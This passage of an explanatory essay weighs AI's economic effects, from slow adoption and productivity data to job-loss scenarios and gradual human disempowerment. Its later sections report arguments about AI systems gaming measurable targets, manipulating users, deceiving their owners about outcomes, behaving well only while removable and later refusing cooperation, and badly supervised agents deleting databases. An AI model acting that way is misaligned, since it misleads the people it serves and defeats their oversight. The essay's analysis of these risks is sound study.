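3. Early adoption: programmers try the agents and learn what they are good for.
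4. Adaptation: firms change how they organise work, and perhaps whether they buy software at all or make their own.

Very fast progress in the first stage need not speed up the last one, which he thinks takes decades and has barely begun even in software. He points to the slow electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came only after they put power wherever they needed it, rearranged the factory around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

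Early figures on AI use fit this account. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on the essay, cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saved 27% of the time in those hours, it would save between 0.1% and 0.9% of all working time. But those figures are from 2024, and people use AI much more now.

Safety is another reason for delay. A firm needs to know how often an AI agent succeeds and whether its failures are predictable. Narayanan gives the example of an agent that is right 70% of the time. If it always succeeds at 70% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, the firm can hand over the tasks it is good at and save 70% of the work. If it fails at random, someone has to check everything. For a task that takes an hour to do and half an hour to check, the firm spends 30 minutes checking and, on average,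 another 18 minutes redoing failures, so it saves only 20% of the work. Most tests of AI agents give the same score in both cases.

Narayanan's team measured this kind of reliability in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that an agent can't yet be general-purpose, fully automatic and safe to use where mistakes have serious consequences, though it can be any two of the three.

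In medicine, the rules add to the delay. Shenk notes that AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it must still deal with device regulators, insurers and licensing boards, and settle who pays when the software misses a tumour. Goldman Sachs, whose forecast is more optimistic, assumes that firms get past such obstacles when doing so is profitable enough. Unlike electricity, AI might also speed up its own adoption by doing some of the paperwork.

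### The test case of software

Programmers adopted AI early and face few regulations, so if AI can raise output quickly anywhere, it should do so in software. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. With AI agents, developers wrote eight times as much code but released only 30% more software.

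Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that writing code was never most of the job. Engineers also decide what to build, test it, fit it into customers' systems and answer for what goes wrong. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes that third eight times faster and the rest takes as long as before, a project takes 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/8) = 0.71 of the original time. A team can then finish about 40% more projects in the same time, not far from the 30% in the study. Even if AI wrote and debugged the code instantly, the team could finish only 50% more.

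The pseudonymous blogger dynomight reports much the same from mathematics. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), dynomight estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive, even though it often does hours of work in a few minutes. But dynomight argues that the gain can't stop there, because they still follow their old routine and have only automated parts of it. Similarly, if batteries suddenly cost 1% of what they do now, people would redesign the whole energy system around them.

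The 50% limit therefore holds only as long as the other two-thirds of the work stays the same. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will, because a firm must answer for its product however good the AI is. They grant that AI will take over more decisions, but expect people to move on to harder ones. Their argument may be right about responsibility for a bank's payment system, but it is less convincing about testing and maintenance, where a more reliable AI would save a lot of human time.

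### Recent advances in AI

It is now hard to argue that AI lacks creativity in mathematics, so part of what Narayanan said in 2026 is already out of date. In July he said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, apart from a few exceptions in narrow areas. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for over 150 years. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the mathematician found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and published a machine-checkable version of 17 million lines. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) adds the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and others of similar stature to the problems solved with AI.

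Narayanan also claims that AI does best where answers are easy to check, as when a computer can check a proof, and this claim has held up better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 paper that he and Kapoor worked on, tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and the original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and the test used agents from mid-2026.

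Neither result is much evidence about economic growth. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not change how a hospital handles its billing, and Narayanan argues that the speed of economic change depends on changes in routine work like this. But this makes his view hard to refute, since it is compatible with almost any advance in AI. He says that AI that improves itself could overturn his view by breaking with past patterns. He doubts that it would change the economy quickly, because new medicines would still need clinical trials and firms would still need to reorganise.

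### Control through ordinary institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI with familiar methods. Companies already use audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs to limit what employees and machines can do, and liability law gives them a reason to do so. An engineer would work like a crane operator, directing a machine that does the heavy lifting. Such control won't happen by itself, so they want laws and professional norms to require it. Narayanan says a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would be dystopian even if the AI behaved perfectly.

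The argument depends heavily on whether firms will pay to supervise AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor think stories of badly supervised agents deleting databases make the news because such incidents are rare. But they admit that nobody has good data on how often firms leave agents unsupervised in important work.

Deliberate misuse needs a separate argument, because a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, say the risk depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Automatic tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. A would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make those harder to get,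 for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer such defences to restrictions on AI models, since freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. They also expect a rough transition for hospitals, schools and power grids with weak security. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but disagrees with them here, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that its makers did not foresee.

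### The productivity J-curve

Economic gains that start slowly can still be large later. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity first falls, or grows more slowly, and then rises steeply. When a firm adopts a major new technology, it invests time and money in training, new routines and better data. Official statistics include the hours workers spend on these investments but mostly omit what that work produces.

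Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces $10 million a year, then moves five of them from their normal jobs to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to $9.5 million and measured productivity falls by 5%, though the missing $0.5 million went into the redesign, which is a valuable investment. Two years later the redesign is finished, all 100 workers are back at their normal jobs, and output is $11 million. Measured productivity is now 16% above its low point, which overstates the improvement because part of the rise is the return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

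Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that computer-related investment of this kind had raised the true level of American TFP to about 16% above the official figure by the end of 2017. The J-curve gives optimists a good reason to be patient, but it can't show that a boom is coming, because a technology that never pays off also begins with years of spending and weak results.

### The latest American figures

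The American economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, by the government's revised estimate, compared with an average of about 3% a year since 1947. Believers in a boom can cite that growth as evidence, but sceptics can point to productivity. Output per hour worked was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, almost exactly the long-run average of about 2%.

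The sceptics have the stronger argument, because productivity is the measure that should rise if AI makes work more efficient. GDP also rises when companies build data centres, whether or not they prove useful, and the AI build-out was one reason the government revised its estimate upwards. A single quarter is also a short period to judge by, and the economy actually grew by only about 1.1% in that time.

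The productivity figure is weak evidence, since nobody knows what it would have been without AI. Between the financial crisis and the pandemic, output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year. Growth is now 0.6 points above that rate, and AI may be part of the reason, but if the right baseline is 2%, there is almost no increase to explain. Productivity growth can easily change by a full point from one year to the next, so a gain as small as the one Acemoglu estimates would be too small to detect, and even a gain of 0.5 points would take years to confirm. Output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment, even if TFP does not improve.

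These figures are evidence against the view that AI has already transformed the American economy, but much weaker evidence against a forecast of rapid growth in the 2030s. Shenk, who judged in May 2026 that the sceptics were winning "on points", suggests watching three more specific signs. If AI is becoming able to do the hard tasks, pay differences between occupations should shrink faster than retraining could explain. If institutional resistance to AI is weakening, its use should spread quickly in regulated fields such as health care. If AI is speeding up discovery, research output should start to grow with computing power instead of with the number of scientists. In May he saw none of these signs, and fewer than 10% of firms in most industries were using AI.

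## The case for rapid job losses and weak demand

AI could also harm the economy by working very well. If adoption is much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, firms may replace office workers faster than those workers can find other jobs at similar pay. People who lose their jobs spend less, so the firms that sell to them lose sales, even though the economy can produce more than ever.

### The "Ghost GDP" scenario

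The best-known version of this story is CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. CitriniResearch, an investment research firm, wrote the text, and its co-author Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur, contributed the idea. Brady (2026) names the firm's founder, James Van Geelen, as the other author. The essay calls itself "a scenario, not a prediction". By the date of the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. The economy gets there in five steps:

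1. Firms replace office staff. AI agents become so good at programming that companies threaten to write their own software instead of buying it. Software makers lose revenue, lay people off and spend the savings on AI. Their customers are cutting staff too, so they need fewer software licences.
2. Wages fall. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Many others do the same, and the competition lowers pay for drivers and service workers.
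3. Spending falls. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so the loss of a few well-paid jobs matters a lot. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters.
4. Loans go bad. Software companies default on debts that they could repay only if customers renewed every year, and life insurers that hold the debts lose money. Then people with excellent credit records start to miss mortgage payments in cities such as San Francisco and Seattle.
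5. Firms with falling sales buy more AI to protect their profits, and the cycle starts again.

Output and productivity rise quickly at first. The essay uses "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the rest of the economy. Taken literally, this can't last, because statisticians count a product in GDP when someone buys it or a firm adds it to its stocks, and no firm keeps stockpiling unsold goods for long. In the essay itself, real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row by the middle of 2027. So the scenario is a boom with very unequal gains, followed by a recession.

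Investors took the essay seriously. IBM shares fell 13% on 23 February, the day after it appeared, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a financial newsletter by Linas, also reports falls of 6.6% for the delivery company DoorDash and 9% for the investment firm KKR, both named in the essay as victims. But software shares had already been falling, and new American tariffs took effect that week, so the essay was at most one of the causes.

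The Kent Clark Center then asked its panel of finance experts whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed, 21% disagreed and 8% strongly disagreed. The panellists were told to assume the boom and judge only its effect on share prices, so their answers provide little evidence about unemployment. One panellist, Anil Kashyap, objected that large organisations can't change nearly as fast as the scenario requires. Fortune (2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities also published a rebuttal, written by Frank Flight and based on current economic data.

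Later data give the scenario little support so far. In the scenario, output per hour rises at rates last seen in the 1950s, but the actual increase was 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The scenario also has the yield on ten-year government bonds falling from 4.3% to 3.2%, starting in late 2026, because investors expect weak spending. The actual yield was 5.02% on 4 December. However, most of the scenario's job losses come in 2027, so the events it describes could still happen, but later than it projects.

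### When automation lowers wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out how wages change as AI takes over more tasks. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and in their model AI takes over the least demanding tasks first. Cheap machine work pushes wages up by making people more valuable at the tasks machines still can't do, but it also pushes wages down by sending more people to compete for those tasks.

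The outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. Wages stay above what a machine would earn as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is the amount of labour and Φ is the share of tasks that AI can do. If capital falls below this level, there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do. Some people have to work on those tasks too, and no firm will pay them more than it would pay for a machine.

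Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor. If automation jumped to 82% before anyone built more capital, wages would fall by about 64%. To keep wages above the machine level, the economy would need about twice its starting capital at 90% automation and more than 21 times its starting capital at 99%.

| Scenario | How automation spreads | Wages |
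|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | AI takes over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | AI can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | AI can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | AI takes over many tasks quickly, but some stay hard for a long time | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

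The last scenario is the closest to Ghost GDP, since AI might quickly learn office work and still struggle with physical work. CitriniResearch says its spiral has "no natural brake", but Korinek and Suh's model has one. Automation makes capital more profitable, so firms build more of it, and workers become scarce again in the jobs that remain. But this takes nine years, which is a long time for someone with a mortgage to wait.

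The results also depend on other assumptions. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages can peak after about ten years even when automation is slow. If society chooses to reserve enough jobs for people, such as judge or priest, wages can keep growing even after machines could do everything.

The model has no unemployment or shortage of customers. Wages collapse while output booms, and growth eventually reaches 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario. The model also treats all households as a single typical one that owns all the capital, so it gets richer even as its wages fall. Real families own very unequal amounts of capital, and many live almost entirely on their pay. The model therefore supports the scenario's claim that wages could fall, but the claim that total spending would fall needs a separate argument.

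### Where the lost wages go

Economists usually reply that income doesn't disappear when firms stop paying it as wages. Suppose a firm replaces a worker on $100,000 a year with AI that costs $20,000. The AI company receives $20,000, the firm's owners gain $80,000, and total income is unchanged. If the worker spent 90% of the money and the new recipients spend 40%, consumption falls by $50,000 and saving rises by the same amount. If the extra saving pays for new factories, houses or data centres, total spending doesn't fall. If the firm uses the $80,000 to cut prices instead, its customers have more to spend on other things.

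This reply fails if owners want to save more than anyone wants to invest. A firm has little reason to build a new shop when its customers are getting poorer. Normally the central bank would lower interest rates until borrowing picked up, but it can't lower them far below zero.

Owners may also spend very little of their gains. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) puts the extra consumption at about 1.6 cents a year for each dollar that AI profits add to the value of people's assets. Spending would be a larger share of the profits themselves. A lasting profit of $1 a year might add $20 to a company's value, so owners would spend 32 cents more a year (20 × 1.6 cents), which is far less than a worker would spend out of a dollar of wages. The 1.6-cent figure is an input for testing a model, so it is only a rough guide.

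Firms might see that layoffs weaken demand and still be unable to stop. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes an industry in which each firm keeps all the savings from a layoff but bears only a small part of the resulting loss in sales. In the paper's example, AI does the work of a $100,000 employee for $30,000, so the firm saves $70,000. New jobs or benefits replace 30% of the lost pay, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses 0.5 × 0.7 × $100,000 = $35,000 in sales. If it has ten firms, the one that laid the worker off loses only $3,500 of that.

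Each further job is harder to automate, so at some point another layoff would still benefit the firm but harm the industry. Firms in a market with very many competitors automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their combined profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would help people but would not change the incentive to automate too many jobs, and that only a tax on automation would remove it.

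Their basic model leaves out spending by the industry's owners. Including it makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it, and *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) reaches the same result for a local economy. In both models, demand falls less when displaced workers replace their income sooner, and the loss would disappear if they quickly found equally well-paid work nearby. The danger depends mostly on how fast the layoffs come and how long people stay out of work.

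Governments can also replace the lost spending. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which turns the Ghost GDP story into a formal model, finds that the gap between output and the income people can spend grows only when no payments to households make up for lost wages. In CitriniResearch's scenario, labour's share of GDP falls by ten points in four years. If owners spend 50 cents less of each dollar than workers do, consumption would fall by about 5% of GDP. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise by only one point of GDP between 2026 and 2028, too little to fill the gap. A government could fill it by borrowing, and CitriniResearch itself notes that the United States ran deficits of 15% of GDP during the pandemic.

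In response, the essay argues that tax revenue would fall just when households needed help, that Congress would debate for too long, and that interest rate cuts can't work because tight credit didn't cause the slump. The political worry is reasonable, but the argument about interest rates is weaker, because cheaper borrowing can raise spending whatever made it fall. It can't, however, make an employer pay $180,000 for work that AI does for $200 a month. A competent government could probably prevent a long slump in demand, but many office workers might still end up permanently worse off.

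Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He thinks this should take priority over cash payments, because workers can demand better pay when jobs are plentiful.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already eliminating jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at the same firms and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it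 had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The paper finds no such gap among experienced workers.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative fall, using a different method that adjusted for events at each firm. By the simpler method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has grown by four percentage points in the year since.

Firms are hiring fewer young people in these jobs, but there is no sign that they are dismissing more of them. The falls in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, and rising interest rates don't explain it well.

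Education is a more serious problem for the study. Employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues account for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. It shrinks to 8 when they also account for interest rates and remote work, and they can't rule out that the remaining gap is zero. Graduates may be having a bad few years for other reasons. But AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the fall, and they find no widespread job losses.

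A more direct test is possible in Denmark, where researchers know which workplaces use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after ChatGPT appeared. Two years later, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

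Young people's share of employment in these occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the roughly 0.6-point fall, or less than a quarter. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early decline. It doesn't rule out that some firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them soon.

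The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work unaided, so they can't explain why the American gap has kept growing. More recent Norwegian data are reassuring about overall employment. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) reports that private employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations between October 2022 and February 2026, against 0.3% in the least exposed.

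### The missing office jobs

American white-collar employment as a whole is also weak. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the missing workers are mostly people firms never hired.

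The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, found a gap twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, which used the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 as the baseline for a similar group of industries. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of either figure.

The timing also suggests that AI didn't start the decline. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the employment peak in the core white-collar industries to November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released and too early for any firm to have replaced workers with it. Those industries have kept producing more with fewer workers, which looks like the first step of Ghost GDP. But private employment elsewhere rose by 4.1% over the same period, so the loss of office jobs has not yet weakened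 the rest of the economy.

A rapid loss of jobs would have to be much faster than the decline so far. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reports on three levels of disruption that Anthropic outlined in September. The loss in the title would come within four years. Losing one in five of 31.9 million jobs over that time would mean losing about 1.6 million a year. Since April 2023, the number of jobs has fallen by about 200,000 a year, an eighth of that rate.

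### Labour's share of income

Workers are also getting a smaller share of what the economy earns. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total of wages, profits and other income from production, in the third quarter of 2026. The share for 2026 as a whole is on track to be below half, which has rarely happened since records began in 1929.

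The fall in labour's share to 49.6% fits the scenario's claim that the gains go to owners, but it is weak evidence that AI is replacing people. The share can fall while pay rises, if profits rise faster. Chip makers have earned enormous profits from the data centre boom, whether or not their chips replace any workers. Oil prices also rose by nearly 41% in 2026, which probably raised the profits of American oil producers. CitriniResearch's forecast of a fall to 46% uses a different measure, which stood at 56% in 2024, so the 49.6% figure does not show that most of the forecast fall has already happened.

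Georgieva, the IMF's head, expects AI's effect to be large but slow to arrive. In October 2026 she called it "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless", the Associated Press reports. She said AI would affect about 40% of jobs worldwide, a figure that includes jobs it improves as well as those it worsens or eliminates. The typical respondent in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expects only a small fall by 2030 in the share of Americans who work or look for work, about what an ageing population would cause anyway.

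## The case for a gradual loss of human control

Work gives people influence as well as income. Employers have to keep their workers reasonably content, and governments depend on the taxes those workers pay. If AI does most of the work, a government could replace the lost wages, but people might still lose most of their influence over companies and governments. Some AI safety researchers think this gradual disempowerment could become permanent, even without a war or a rogue AI. CBS News covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), where one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

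### Measurable targets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI systems learn largely by trial and error, so they become best at goals that people can measure quickly. For example, an AI system can test thousands of messages to learn which ones get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because the answer comes years later and nobody can reduce it to a score.

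A city might use AI to fight crime and judge the results by the number of complaints and by how safe people say they feel. At first the AI improves both measures by preventing crime. Once the easy gains are gone, hiding police failures and discouraging complaints may be easier than preventing more crime. Christiano expects companies to change in a similar way, serving their customers as long as that is the best way to make a profit and later manipulating them and capturing regulators.

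For a while, people can correct such failures by choosing better measures. The city could count hospital admissions for stab wounds as well as complaints. But as AI systems become more complex, people need AI to do the checking, and the makers of that AI also have to train it on something measurable. Christiano thinks large reforms would eventually fail because millions of AI systems, each pursuing its own simple target, would work against them.

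He also doubts that everyone would ever agree that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and experts would honestly disagree about whether the world was improving. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared the later stages to having 100 billion employees whom nobody could do without and who could stop anyone who tried.

Schools that teach to the test have the same problem on a small scale. Christiano grants that the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, but AI searches far more widely for ways to raise a score. Today's language models fit his account less neatly, because they also learn from human writing and can discuss whether a political candidate would be a good choice. But companies also train them on people's ratings, which can reward the wrong thing.

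*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs that Claude might distort users' view of reality, make value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for any of these, but the rate rose over time, and users rated such conversations higher. The researchers saw only the conversations, so they couldn't tell how many users were worse off afterwards.

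### Why institutions need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors extend the worry to society as a whole. Their argument has six steps:

1. States, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and it needs most people to obey the law willingly. A company needs workers and customers. A culture needs people to carry it on, so a belief that stopped its followers from working would tend to die out.
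2. AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in almost all of these roles, including decision-making, art and companionship.
3. Competition pushes institutions to use it. A company that keeps human managers loses business to faster rivals.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. Elections and property rights remain, but people have less power to back them up.
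5. Each institution's drift speeds up the others'. Companies that no longer need workers lobby for laws that favour AI, and voters who get their news and company from AI may be less likely to object.
6. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly as instructed. The argument also doesn't require any AI to seek power.

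The word "partly" in the first step is important, because institutions have reasons besides labour to treat people well. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. Habit, law and sympathy also play a part, but nobody knows how well institutions would treat people if they no longer needed workers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical review, accepts the argument about culture, which is that ideas have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that AI labour would remove this limit.

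### A state that taxes AI instead of workers

The American federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, which people pay mostly on their wages. Suppose a hypothetical country gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 20% from taxes on company profits. AI then replaces most office work, and wages fall. The government sensibly raises taxes on AI companies until wages supply only 10% of its revenue, and uses the money to pay every citizen a generous income.

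A general strike is now much less of a threat. If half of all workers stopped work, the government would lose 5% of its revenue, compared with 40% in the past.

Government spending on people also stops paying for itself. At a tax rate of 30%, training that costs $10,000 and raises a person's lifetime earnings by $50,000 returns $15,000 in tax. If competition from AI cuts the rise in earnings to $5,000, the government gets back only $1,500. It might still pay for the training out of goodwill, but a power station for data centres would bring in more revenue.

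Meanwhile, the AI companies gain the influence that workers have lost. If five of them pay most of the country's taxes, ministers will take it seriously when one threatens to move abroad. If AI also does much of the work of the police and the army, a leader who wants to ignore an election result no longer needs thousands of people willing to carry out the orders.

Citizens could still vote the government out, and with more free time they might take more interest in politics. The example shows only that a popular and apparently fair policy can remove some of a government's reasons to listen to its citizens.

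Countries that live on oil are the nearest precedent. Saudi Arabia and Qatar fund public services from oil and gas, tax their citizens little and give them little political say. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it is one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which is encouraging for other established democracies. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so we can't learn from Norway what happens when hardly anyone's work is needed.

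### How this differs from job loss and from a takeover

Good redistribution would solve most of the problems that mass unemployment causes, but it would not be enough to prevent a gradual loss of human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. Suppose the government in the example pays everyone $60,000 a year and then decides to cut this to $40,000. People could stop the cut, or elect someone to reverse it, only if they had kept their influence. How a country redistributes money may therefore matter as much as how much it pays. For example, if citizens owned shares in AI companies with full voting rights, those shares would probably be harder to take away than a benefit.

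In a takeover, an AI system seizes power from people who are trying to keep it. Gradual disempowerment requires no such system or plot, but it could make a takeover easier. The second half of Christiano's essay describes AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would behave well while people could still remove them, because good behaviour would earn them more responsibility. During a war or a natural disaster, they might stop cooperating. Many automated systems could then fail at once, and generals might find that their orders are not carried out. One of Kulveit's co-authors is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it raises the risk of a takeover.

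### Legal control by owners and voters

One objection is that AI systems own no property and cast no votes. Shareholders can dismiss a board and voters can dismiss a government, however capable the staff are. Landowners have lived on rent for centuries without doing useful work, and perhaps everyone could do the same.

Christiano answers that owners need to know what is going on. He imagines investors trying to use their profits to change the world, while the AI advisers around them make them believe they are succeeding. Duvenaud points to kings and aristocrats who kept their titles long after losing their power. The British monarch, for example, still formally appoints the prime minister.

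The royal example is weaker than it looks, because kings lost power to people with money, armies and ambitions of their own. AI systems that only follow instructions would have no reason to push their owners aside. But the example does show that a legal right can survive for centuries after its holder can no longer use it.

Legal ownership also protects some people much better than others. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the stock held by households. If ownership were the main source of influence left, control would remain with a minority of humans.

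In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a February 2025 reply to critics, Kulveit complains that people tend to solve the problem in one institution by assuming that another still works. They say that the state will tax the AI companies, voters will control the state, and a free press will inform the voters. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all of them fail if the institutions weaken together.

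### Help from AI advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people should hand over much of government to AI if it is well aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend, because it would be more competent than human officials and have better motives. But it is unclear whose intentions it would follow. If AI officials serve the state in general, human leaders may end up approving whatever the officials propose. If they serve the president personally, the country is close to a dictatorship, though citizens and other parts of the state would probably resist that.

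Loyal AI advisers for ordinary citizens seem more promising. An adviser could read a 1,000-page bill overnight and explain to its user who would gain and who would lose. This would address Christiano's fear that human reasoning can't keep up.

An online discussion, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, contains a similar dispute. One contributor says even complete technical success would not be enough, because nobody knows what to do with it. Another replies that corrigible AI, which helps people notice and correct its mistakes, is meant for this kind of problem.

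Advisers can help citizens understand how their government is failing, but they do less to give citizens the bargaining power to change it. They would therefore help most in the early years, while people's jobs, taxes and votes still gave them that power. They would also have to be honest, and the ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that users don't always prefer honest advice.

### Competition and resistance

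The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and his co-authors for describing a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In their account, every feedback loop makes matters worse. But people have historically interpreted new technologies, organised against them and often changed their course. The American elections of November 2026, in which opponents of data centre construction did well, are a recent example.

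Small differences in how much a loss of influence in one area spreads to others, or in how much the public resists, can decide whether people keep losing influence, and no one has measured either. Suppose that when people lose one point of influence over the economy, the state or culture, they lose 0.3 points over each of the other two the following year. The yearly losses are then 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, which adds up to 2.5 points. If they lose 0.5 points over each instead, each year's total loss is as large as the last and the process never stops. If public resistance then undoes a third of each new loss, the total levels off at 3 points.

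Christiano expects countries that resist by slowing down to fall behind economically and militarily. How far behind depends on how fast AI makes economies grow. If keeping people in charge cut a country's growth from 3% a year to 2%, its economy would be about a fifth smaller than its rivals' after 25 years, which many voters might accept. If it cut growth from 30% to 20%, the economy would be only about a seventh the size of its rivals'. Competition is therefore a serious obstacle to keeping people in charge if growth becomes explosive, but a much smaller one if AI's economic effects stay modest. Countries could also agree on common limits, as most have done for chemical weapons.

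Jedlička still sees a danger, because he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval in society, much as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. If he is right, open conflict becomes more likely and a quiet, gradual loss of control less so.

### How to tell whether it is happening

The prediction is hard to test because the world may look fine for years while it comes true. Rising incomes, regular elections, scandals and protests are all compatible with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the prediction more precise by requiring that people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Handing a task to AI is not enough, because people routinely delegate decisions and keep the power to change the rules.

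This definition suggests practical tests. A welfare office that uses AI to decide claims could try working without it for one week a year. If the office managed this in 2027 but not in 2035, the public would have lost one way to reverse its decision to use AI. Researchers could also check whether governments still reverse AI projects that voters reject, and what share of tax revenue comes from people's work. Several bad results would support Kulveit's argument, while ten years of heavy AI use with good results would count against it. Only the claim that a loss is permanent can't be tested in advance.

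No accepted measure yet exists for loss of human control across a whole society. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control but left out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". They compared 12 scenarios and used economic impact to judge how severe and lasting each would be. That method would miss the loss of control in a society that was still rich.

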